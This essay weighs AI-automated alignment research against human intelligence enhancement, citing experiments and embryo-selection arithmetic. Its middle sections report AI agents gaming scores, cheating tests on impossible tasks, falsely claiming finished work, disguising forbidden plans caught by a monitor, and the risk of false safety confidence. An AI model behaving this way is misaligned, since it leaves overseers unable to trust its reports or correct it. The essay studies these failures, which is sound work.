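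Yudkowsky also objects that an AI has to understand human psychology, game theory and computer security to do alignment research, and that it would need the same knowledge to defeat its makers. An AI that worked only on biology, for instance to help raise human intelligence, could know less about these subjects, although he thinks even building that AI would probably be fatal. Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science. But companies already train their models on internet text that covers all of these subjects, and he thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

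Carlsmith spends most of his essay on another problem, that people may be unable to evaluate the research. Because training rewards whatever the evaluators approve of, an AI might learn to cheat on the tests (reward hacking) or to agree with the evaluators' existing opinions (sycophancy). The evaluators also might not understand its work well enough to judge it.

### Which research can people check?

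Some alignment research produces a score. Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising an AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and researchers try to train a stronger model from those labels so that it ends up better than its teacher. If $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, and $m$ is its accuracy under the new method, the score is

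$$\frac{m-w}{s-w}.$$

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the bad labels did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat responses and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, or about 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000.

AI agents need some supervision even when their work has a clear score. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. The method with the best score on chat also worked on mathematics and programming, but another successful method failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. The method improved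 the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't adapt it well enough.

Most science can't be judged by a single number. For example, researchers have found that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that an AI agent trained a model on only the style of such answers and didn't see the bad behaviour spread. That might mean style doesn't matter, the agent used too little data, or another model would have reacted differently. A reviewer has to judge which explanation is most likely, but further experiments could test all of them. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this, and he is fairly optimistic about evaluating it because people have a good record of evaluating physics and biology.

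Conceptual research deals with questions that people can't settle by experiment or proof, at least not by the time they need the answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AIs could debate a question while a person judged, in the hope that lies would be easier to spot than to tell convincingly. Researchers have since been able to test the idea, but at first they could do little but think and argue about it. People have a worse record on such questions, as the history of philosophy and politics shows. Yudkowsky has pointed out that effective altruists couldn't decide in ten years whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, although both are human and, as far as he knows, honest. He expects judging between AIs to be much harder.

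Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Reviewers can evaluate work directly or ask whether they trust its source. For example, most people who rely on a physics textbook haven't checked the equations, but they know something about the professors who wrote it. Automated experiments could help with both kinds of evaluation. AI researchers could run thousands of debates on questions with known answers to find out which rules help the judge. They could also study how an AI's behaviour changes from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't, and trace what happens inside the AI. Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for tracing an AI's inner workings, because people can see whether the results are good.

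It isn't clear how much a weak judge can gain from better methods. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided it into small pieces and listened to AIs debate each one. But an MVP only has to match the best human experts, so its reviewers would be closer to colleagues than to amateurs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers could build one without major conceptual advances that people can assess only by argument, though he expects the later steps to superintelligence to need some.

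### How honest research could produce false confidence

The most direct challenge to this plan comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI tries to mislead anyone. In the paper's scenario, each AI in a series helps to prepare an "overall safety assessment" of the next, an estimate of how likely that next AI is to be covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The developers release the next AI if the estimate is low enough, so an underestimate could be fatal.

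Preparing such an assessment involves what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't say how they know. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about what a far more capable successor would do if it had a real chance to seize power. Researchers can't safely give the successor that chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how relevant it is.

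Carlsmith is optimistic about experiments, but an AI could run every experiment correctly and its developers could still draw the wrong conclusion about safety, because that conclusion depends on judgement. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, but thinks people could do most of the conceptual work without AI help. Bowkis and colleagues think every stage of the research requires judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to build the test and how to read the results, and each decision can affect the final assessment.

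Human researchers make bad judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes will be of a kind that no person would think to check for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. AI will also produce far more research than people have time to read, and it may eventually rely on arguments that they can't follow.

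Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. People can catch most mistakes of this kind fairly easily, but the argument is about what happens when they can't.

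Evidence is also hard to combine when it rests on a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is safe. All ten depend on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, so if the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much this can matter. Suppose that developers start out thinking that the new AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A paper always reaches a reassuring conclusion about a safe AI, and does so half the time about a dangerous one. Ten independent papers would all reassure them about a dangerous AI only once in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ cases, so after ten reassuring papers they would put the chance of danger at about 0.1%. Now suppose that there is a probability $q$ that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case every paper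 is reassuring whatever the AI is like. The chance of danger is then

$$\frac{q+(1-q)/2^{10}}{1+q+(1-q)/2^{10}}.$$

If $q$ is 10%, this comes to about 9%, more than 90 times the original estimate, even though no experiment contains a mistake. Adding 90 more papers that rely on the same theory would leave it at about 9%. One reassuring paper of the same quality that didn't rely on the theory would cut it to about 5%. Running more copies of the same AI is therefore a poor way to become confident, unless some of them test the assumptions the others share.

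Shared assumptions are harder to deal with because researchers may not know they share them. Copies of an AI have the same training, their reviewers have similar biases, and both may have learned from the same papers. Methods for dividing up a hard question, such as debate, don't yet have a good way to combine uncertain answers when the uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI could condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to examine closely. They also propose hiding known errors in a set of papers to see which kinds of review find them.

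Nobody has yet measured how often serious errors would survive a good review, so the paper gives reasons to expect false confidence without showing how common it would be. Some of the argument applies to the humans-only route too, since people also share assumptions and miss mistakes. However, automation could force a company to decide much sooner whether a powerful AI is safe to release.

### What AI researchers can do so far

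There is now some good evidence for problems where solutions can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to repair, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix a small open model. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared the results.

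For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and didn't allow the agents to copy the behaviour of a stronger AI.

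According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are strong evidence that AI can find useful fixes for a failure that people have already identified and learned to measure.

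The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of these failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

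Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Human guidance didn't seem to matter much either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. But Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different direction helped a lot, so the value of guidance may depend on the problem.

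Another experiment came closer to the MVP plan, because a weaker AI helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The experiment used the same automated audit to set the target and score the result, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit.

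A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from this cheating.

This research doesn't test whether AI can discover a failure that has no benchmark. It also doesn't show whether the repairs would last through extensive further training, or whether a model that scores well would behave well in real use. Chen and colleagues worry that the most dangerous failures could be rare or new, in which case agents would have no score to improve.

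Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to measure progress. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, and gave the main question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference submissions.

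The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with sensible ideas much like the authors' own. But they gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Its AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and often pointed out the same faults that the human experts found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

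A second system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model, although this system spent its whole budget in just over two days. But two questions are a very small sample, and only the one about personas is close to alignment. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their results don't show what agents could do with a good human supervisor. They plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

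### How much of the research is automated?

These experiments measure what AI can do on particular tasks, not how much of a laboratory's research it does. The companies' own claims are hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol in July with saving its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but didn't mention this in the model's 81-page safety document. Anthropic has pointed to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is better evidence, but it measures the pace of the work, not AI's share of it.

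Peer review is another possible measure, since reviewers have accepted a few papers written mostly by AI. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter.

The remaining human share matters because it limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast, and people do the rest at the old pace, the research goes

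$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

times as fast. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI can do 80% of alignment research 20 times as fast. The whole would go about four times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only make it five. If AI could do 90% of the work of making models more capable at the same speed, that work would go about seven times as fast. Alignment would fall behind even though AI had sped it up a great deal. Capability research may well be easier to automate, because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, it usually has clearer measures of success.

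A laboratory could close this gap by leaving more of the judgement to AI, but judgement is what people have the least reason to trust AI with. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose keeping people in the research and training AI specifically to work with them on everything from choosing problems to interpreting results. They claim this would be both safer and faster than full automation, but they give no data, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people add little once a problem has a good way to score results. The idea makes more sense for the open-ended work that the agents failed at in Kirgis and colleagues' test, where someone needed to notice that a line of research was not working.

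In that kind of work, people would probably make the research better but slower, at least once AI could do most of the rest. A developer could reduce the delay by having AI do the routine experiments and saving its experts for the assumptions the safety assessment depends on. The experts would still need time to examine those assumptions, and a company with little lead time might be unwilling to allow it.

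## Could people be made intelligent enough to solve the problem, and how soon?

The humans-only and AI-assisted routes both depend on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. The enhanced-human route tries to produce people who are better at judging it. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who make their case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

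Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people aren't intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Alchemists, for example, sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Albert Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could have shown him its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, so that they would still make plenty of mistakes but wouldn't be systematically overconfident.

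In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly accept 10% of failed solutions, and only 9% of the solutions they accept work. If enhanced reviewers wrongly accepted only 0.1% of failures, 91% of accepted solutions would work. But nobody knows whether greater intelligence lowers this error rate. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked. Any hope of a lower rate therefore has to rest on people more intelligent than any who have lived, and there is no direct evidence about them.

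Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has the most detailed plan for creating such people. According to *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years at MIRI before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic enhancement. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he aims to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this would be an IQ of 205, although no test can measure that high. On a normal curve, only about one person in a trillion would reach it, so probably nobody ever has. He doesn't aim higher because a bigger change would bring more risk.

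Yudkowsky and Soares say AI development would have to stop before enhanced researchers could solve alignment. A large number of them would need years or decades, and they probably couldn't do it under the pressure of an arms race, even if AI had supplied the medical technology that enhanced them. Enhancement is therefore mainly a proposal for how to use the time a halt would provide. Yudkowsky and Soares also call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, and want humanity to invest in several alternatives.

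### Selecting embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that parents can already buy. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A company reads the DNA in a few cells from each and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose to have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

The gain is limited because the embryos are siblings, and siblings have only about half as much genetic variation among them as the whole population. Let $r^2$ be the share of the variation in intelligence that the score explains by its direct effect on a child, and let $m_n$ be the expected highest value among $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. The expected gain over a random embryo, in IQ points, is then

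$$G = 15\,m_n\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}.$$

The value of $m_n$ is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, so doubling the number of embryos raises the gain by only a third.

The main dispute is about $r^2$. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev put it at 4.9% for the scores then available and argued that even a perfect score of this type would reach only 14%. At 14%, the formula gives a gain of at most about 6 points from ten embryos, which matches his simulation. He points out that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Gwern's older estimate, in *Embryo selection*, allowed for an $r^2$ of 33%, and so a gain of 9 points.

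Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo tests, made a larger claim in September 2026, when it advertised a score that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). That figure is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Compared with an average embryo, the expected gain is about 7 points from choosing the best of ten, or about 5 from choosing the best of five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of 2.5 points with five embryos.

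| Source of the estimate | $r^2$ | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev, existing scores | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Gusev, ceiling | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gwern, ceiling | 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |

Nucleus's 19% is compatible with a ceiling of 14% because the two figures measure different things. Nucleus adjusted its figure for errors in the intelligence test, a short verbal and numerical quiz that volunteers took for the UK Biobank research project. The quiz has a reliability of about 0.6, so 19% of the differences in true ability corresponds to about 11% or 12% of the differences in quiz results. That is more than twice Gusev's figure for existing scores but below his ceiling.

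The claim is possible, but outside bodies aren't convinced. Freedom Bunker reports that the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors shouldn't yet use polygenic screening on patients at all.

Parents would often gain less than the formula predicts, because many don't have ten healthy embryos and the best one may not implant. *PEStimate* (2026), which describes a calculator for disease screening, found that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high because they ignored failed implantation. The same correction applies to intelligence. With Nucleus's figures, if the best of ten embryos failed to implant, parents who used the second-best would gain about 4.6 points instead of 7.1.

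Scores can also perform worse in a clinic than in a large database. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) compared choosing embryos by breast cancer score with choosing them by the usual grading of embryo quality. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that difference would affect a child's health.

Companies sell the tests anyway. In May, NPR's Rob Stein reported on firms that let parents select for traits, including Herasight, which offers IQ as one of them (*These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* described Nucleus as predicting intelligence and screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the cost of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000 and the number of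 screened children worldwide in 2025 at several hundred.

A gain of 7 IQ points wouldn't make an ordinary child a genius, but it could matter if enough parents used the method. If a tenth of all children gained half a standard deviation, people with an IQ above 160 would become about 1.6 times as common. That would take more than ten million screened births a year.

### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

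Benson-Tilsen wants a much larger gain than choosing among ten embryos can give. Finding a genome ten standard deviations above average on a polygenic score by chance would mean searching through about $10^{23}$ people. Breeders avoid such a search by selecting in every generation, so each round starts from the best of the last. If scientists could do the same with cells in a dish, they wouldn't have to wait for each generation to grow up.

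The cells would have to go through meiosis, the division that makes sperm and eggs and reshuffles the chromosomes. Researchers would read the DNA of the new cells, keep those with the best scores, combine them in pairs and repeat the process. Choosing the best of ten siblings gains about 1.1 standard deviations on the score itself, so roughly ten such rounds would gain ten or more if the useful variation didn't run out. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this would cost about $100,000 and take a few months, once someone had learned to put cells through meiosis and keep them growing afterwards. Researchers could also edit many variants directly with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at chosen places, or assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes.

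The main obstacle is then correcting the chemical marks that help control which genes are active in the embryo. Sperm and eggs carry the right marks, but cells from a laboratory dish don't. Nobody yet knows how to correct the marks reliably in a human cell, and a child made from a cell with the wrong marks might not develop healthily. Benson-Tilsen considers this a bigger problem than finding out which genome to make. Using chromosomes from natural sperm or eggs might avoid it.

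Some of the necessary work is under way for other reasons. City News Service reports that Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, but describes such work as early-stage research. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many places in an embryo's genome "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so he isn't neutral, but Benson-Tilsen also treats the biology as unfinished.

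### Would 50 IQ points be enough?

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the gain takes only one line of arithmetic. If a score has a correlation $r$ with intelligence, and selection raises the score by $S$ standard deviations, the expected gain in IQ points is

$$\Delta = 15\,r\,S.$$

He starts from an existing score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, and rounds this down to one ninth. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of one ninth, or one third. Selecting for a score ten standard deviations higher would then raise intelligence by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

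Ten standard deviations of selection would take an average child to an IQ of 150. Benson-Tilsen's goal is 205, which would take 21 standard deviations with the same genetic score. Scientists could start from the DNA of exceptional parents, and in his later writing he describes a gain of 30 or 50 points as enough to turn a genius into a world-class genius. But children inherit only part of what makes their parents exceptional. If both parents have an IQ of about 155 and children inherit 70% of their parents' advantage over the average, roughly the share of IQ differences that he attributes to genes, their child would start with an expected IQ of about 139. Adding 50 points would bring it to 189.

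The 50-point gain also depends on the genetic variants in the score causing differences in intelligence. A score can look accurate when strangers are compared because people with similar ancestry often live in similar places and have similar incomes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion article that calls for regulation, says that many of the effects in existing scores come from these environmental differences and aren't biological. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. With Gusev's figure of 4.9%, ten standard deviations of selection would add about 33 points instead of 50. His ceiling of 14% would allow 56, and Nucleus's 19% would give 65. Weak prediction within families was a serious objection a few years ago, but it will matter much less if independent researchers confirm the newer scores.

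It's much harder to know whether the formula still works at ten standard deviations. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) found that prediction was linear across the range it studied. People whose polygenic scores were three standard deviations above average had an advantage of about one to two standard deviations in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. They had almost no more behaviour problems than people at the other extreme. This is evidence for gains of perhaps 15 to 30 IQ points, but ten standard deviations is far beyond anyone in the study, and almost certainly beyond anyone who has ever lived.

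The line could bend for several reasons. Many variants may do the same job, so having all of them would help little more than having half. A brain with every helpful variant might also need more energy than a body can supply, or a head too large for birth. Benson-Tilsen discusses a general version of this worry, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made people more intelligent with a simple change but didn't, that change would probably have left them with fewer descendants.

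Benson-Tilsen has good answers to part of this objection. Our ancestors' brains had to run on limited food, while people in rich countries can easily eat enough to fuel a brain that uses more energy. People might also accept having fewer descendants in return for greater intelligence. And evolution could remove harmful mutations only so fast, so removing those that remain might help without any hidden drawback. These answers make it likely that there is room for improvement, but they don't show that there is room for 50 points, let alone 105. His figure is best treated as what would happen if nothing went wrong outside the range that anyone has studied.

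### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. It would also let a project choose people who had already shown they were honest and good at research. But the available methods for adults are weaker or more speculative.

One approach is to edit the genes in an adult's brain cells. Doctors would have to get the editing tools into a very large number of cells, and those tools can damage DNA. Even successful edits would do much less than the same changes in an embryo, because by adulthood many of the relevant genes have already had their effect and some of the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. Benson-Tilsen estimates a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls that optimistic.

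Brain interfaces use electrodes to read signals from nerve cells and send signals back. Connecting a brain to a computer wouldn't obviously help with hard thinking, because nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since nerve cells already organise themselves around useful connections. An implant might add fast links between distant parts of one brain, or let two people share some of their thinking.

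Current brain implants are far too crude for this. According to his overview, implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections in 2024, while a large effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. The electrodes also killed more nerve cells than they recorded from, which would be disastrous at that scale. Linking two people might take perhaps a hundredth as many connections, so he expects that to become possible sooner, but he isn't sure it would make them much better at philosophy.

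Other suggestions are even more speculative. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown nerve cells into a brain, if someone could grow good ones and get them to connect properly. Drugs might restore a childlike ability to learn, though Benson-Tilsen hasn't studied this enough to know whether it makes sense. He dismisses better sleep, brain training and existing drugs as far too weak.

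Adult methods might not even be quicker to develop. Researchers can learn which genes matter from millions of living people, but they have no comparable data for brain implants. They would have to treat a volunteer, perhaps wait a year, and then find out whether the person had become more intelligent or had just practised the tests more. Animal experiments can help with safety but can't show whether a treatment improves human reasoning. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks adult enhancement would take decades without a huge programme of parallel experiments. He admits he could be wrong, and says he would probably join such a programme if one existed.

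### How long would it take?

The germline method, which changes the DNA that children inherit, has the clearest timetable. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) estimates that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a working technique in 5 to 10 years. Another commenter, who calls his own figure a wild guess, expects about 50 years. He assumes regulators would want to watch one generation of lightly modified children grow up before allowing a second generation with gains of even 20 or 30 points.

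The following schedules use those estimates. The other figures are assumptions, including only two years for trials and approval on the fast schedule.

| Stage | Fast | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the technique | 5 years | 10 years |
| Test it and get approval | 2 years | 20 years |
| Pregnancy | 1 year | 1 year |
| Childhood and training | 20 years | 25 years |
| Solve alignment | 5 years | 20 years |
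| Total | 33 years | 76 years |

A project that began in 2027 would finish in 2060 on the fast schedule or in 2103 on the slower one. The first section assumed, as an illustration, that developers would otherwise leave the safety range in 8 years. On that assumption, the fast schedule would require 25 years of restraint.

More money could shorten only part of this process. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that "carefully targeted" AI for biotechnology could also speed up the work. It could, for instance, search for ways to correct the chemical marks on DNA or predict which edits were safe. But even if AI made the development stage ten times as fast, the fast schedule would fall only from 33 years to about 28 and a half. Children would still need about two decades to become researchers. An AI that could do biology that quickly might itself be dangerous, as Yudkowsky has warned.

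The usual objection is that enhancement would come far too late. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) argues that a child born today won't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, so enhancement would do nothing if AGI arrived within 15 years. Benson-Tilsen accepts this conclusion but doesn't think anyone should be confident that AGI will arrive so soon. He thinks current AI systems get most of their abilities from copying human writing and still lack much of the ability to think of new ideas. METR's finding that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast makes this view harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that AGI is close.

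He also argues that even a solution decades away is worth speeding up. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of AGI arriving if it hasn't already, and that its arrival would be fatal unless enhanced people had already made the world safe. The chance that the world survives to year $t$ is then $0.95^t$, which is about 12.9% for 40 years and 7.7% for 50. Finishing in 40 years instead of 50 would therefore raise the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance of AGI were 10%, the gain would be only about 1 percentage point.

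These figures assume that enhanced people would succeed. If they would succeed only half the time, the benefits would be half as large. The benefits also depend heavily on restraint in AI development. If restraint cut the annual chance of AGI from 5% to 2.5%, finishing ten years earlier would save the world in about 8% of cases, again assuming that the enhanced people succeed. A halt would therefore make enhancement more valuable. Benson-Tilsen argues that delay helps only if people have something to do with the time, so enhancement might also make a halt more useful.

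His reply is a convincing answer to the view that research on enhancement is pointless, but a less convincing reason to rely on enhancement. Even on the fast schedule, the chance of finishing before AGI arrives would be only 18% if AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, and 3% if it had a 10% chance.

### Would they still have human motives?

Enhanced people would have an important advantage over AI if they could be trusted as much as ordinary people. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as already aligned in a way that AI isn't, because the most intelligent people have much the same emotions and social motives as everyone else. Enhancement would make people modestly more intelligent without replacing the brain that produced those motives. They would also only have to become clever enough to design a superintelligence, rather than stay sane while turning into one.

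It seems reasonable to expect people with modest gains in intelligence to keep ordinary human motives, since very intelligent people don't appear to have a completely different set of desires. It's harder to be sure at an IQ of 205, because genetic variants selected for raising test scores might also affect personality in ways that become visible only at the extremes. Still, the enhanced person would have a human body and childhood, so the risk of alien motives is probably much smaller than with AI.

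Carlsmith argues that ordinary human motives may not be good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but they think the danger is manageable if the participants start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

Those safeguards fit adults better than children. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, and a germline change raises intelligence from the start of life. A project could wait until the children grew up and choose the kindest, but it would have no control over the rest. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would have access, because he thinks restricting the technology would be impractical and wrong. Unlike a plan to enhance a small, carefully chosen team, his would let millions of parents use it, in the hope that some of the children will also turn out to be wise.

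Wide access would reduce the danger of one group dominating everyone else, but the first users could still become a close community. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that these users might make the same mistakes and fail to challenge each other's. The public might also trust them too much and let them build an AI that it would forbid anyone else to build. Some might grow up resentful if other people persecuted them. He presents these as possible dangers to investigate and doesn't believe all of them are likely.

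### Could enhancement bring dangerous AI sooner?

The most serious objection is that enhanced people might speed up AI development more than alignment. Benson-Tilsen himself gives the strongest version. Intelligent people often like technical puzzles, and AI companies can offer them high salaries and status. Researchers who work on making AI more capable can also quickly test whether an idea improves the system and combine it with other people's ideas. In alignment, many of the important problems may not appear until someone has built a very capable AI, and progress may consist mostly of learning why proposed solutions fail.

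A moderate rise in intelligence could help AI companies more than it helps alignment research. Thousands of somewhat cleverer engineers would be very useful to an AI company, while alignment may need a few people of extraordinary ability who are also patient and willing to doubt themselves. Embryo selection would produce somewhat cleverer people long before anyone could produce extraordinary ones. Governments might gain less than AI companies or alignment research, since passing a law depends more on persuasion and time than on difficult ideas.

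A commenter on the essay offers some evidence for this worry. He estimates that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are working to prevent an AI catastrophe, even now that the danger is widely known. He concludes that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that this would make it more important to influence other traits too, perhaps through better parenting. His reply doesn't help much if nobody can measure wisdom well enough to select for it.

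Benson-Tilsen had made the opposite case two months earlier in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He asks whether making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. If it wouldn't, he thinks making people more intelligent would probably help, because it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest. But he acknowledges in the second essay that society's laws and customs have had a long time to adapt to people as they are now. A sudden change in either direction could therefore do harm even if today's level isn't ideal.

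His better argument is that making AI safe takes more new ideas than causing a disaster with it. Similarly, building a reactor that melts down takes much less knowledge than building one that produces power safely. With AI, people can't learn by trial and error if the first failure kills everyone, and greater intelligence should help most where people have to get something right by thinking. It might also help AI researchers see the danger in their own work. If many people who were plainly cleverer than those researchers refused to build AGI, companies would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance.

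Which effect is larger probably depends on what the law allows when the enhanced people grow up. If companies are still free to build more capable AI, they will hire many of the most talented people, and the rest may have too little time to solve alignment. If governments have stopped that work, enhanced researchers will have fewer opportunities to do harm and much more time to work on alignment. But Benson-Tilsen points out that a halt would be easiest to enforce on projects that need huge data centres. Enhanced researchers might be especially good at finding new methods that need only ordinary computers, which inspectors would struggle to detect.

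### The children

A germline project would also impose risks on people who couldn't consent to them, unlike adults who volunteer for a brain implant. Benson-Tilsen answers that scientists could also select variants for physical and mental health, so the child might be better off than it would otherwise have been. This could work for known risks, but it wouldn't protect the child from side effects that appear only in new combinations of thousands of variants. A trial couldn't rule these out until its first subjects had grown old.

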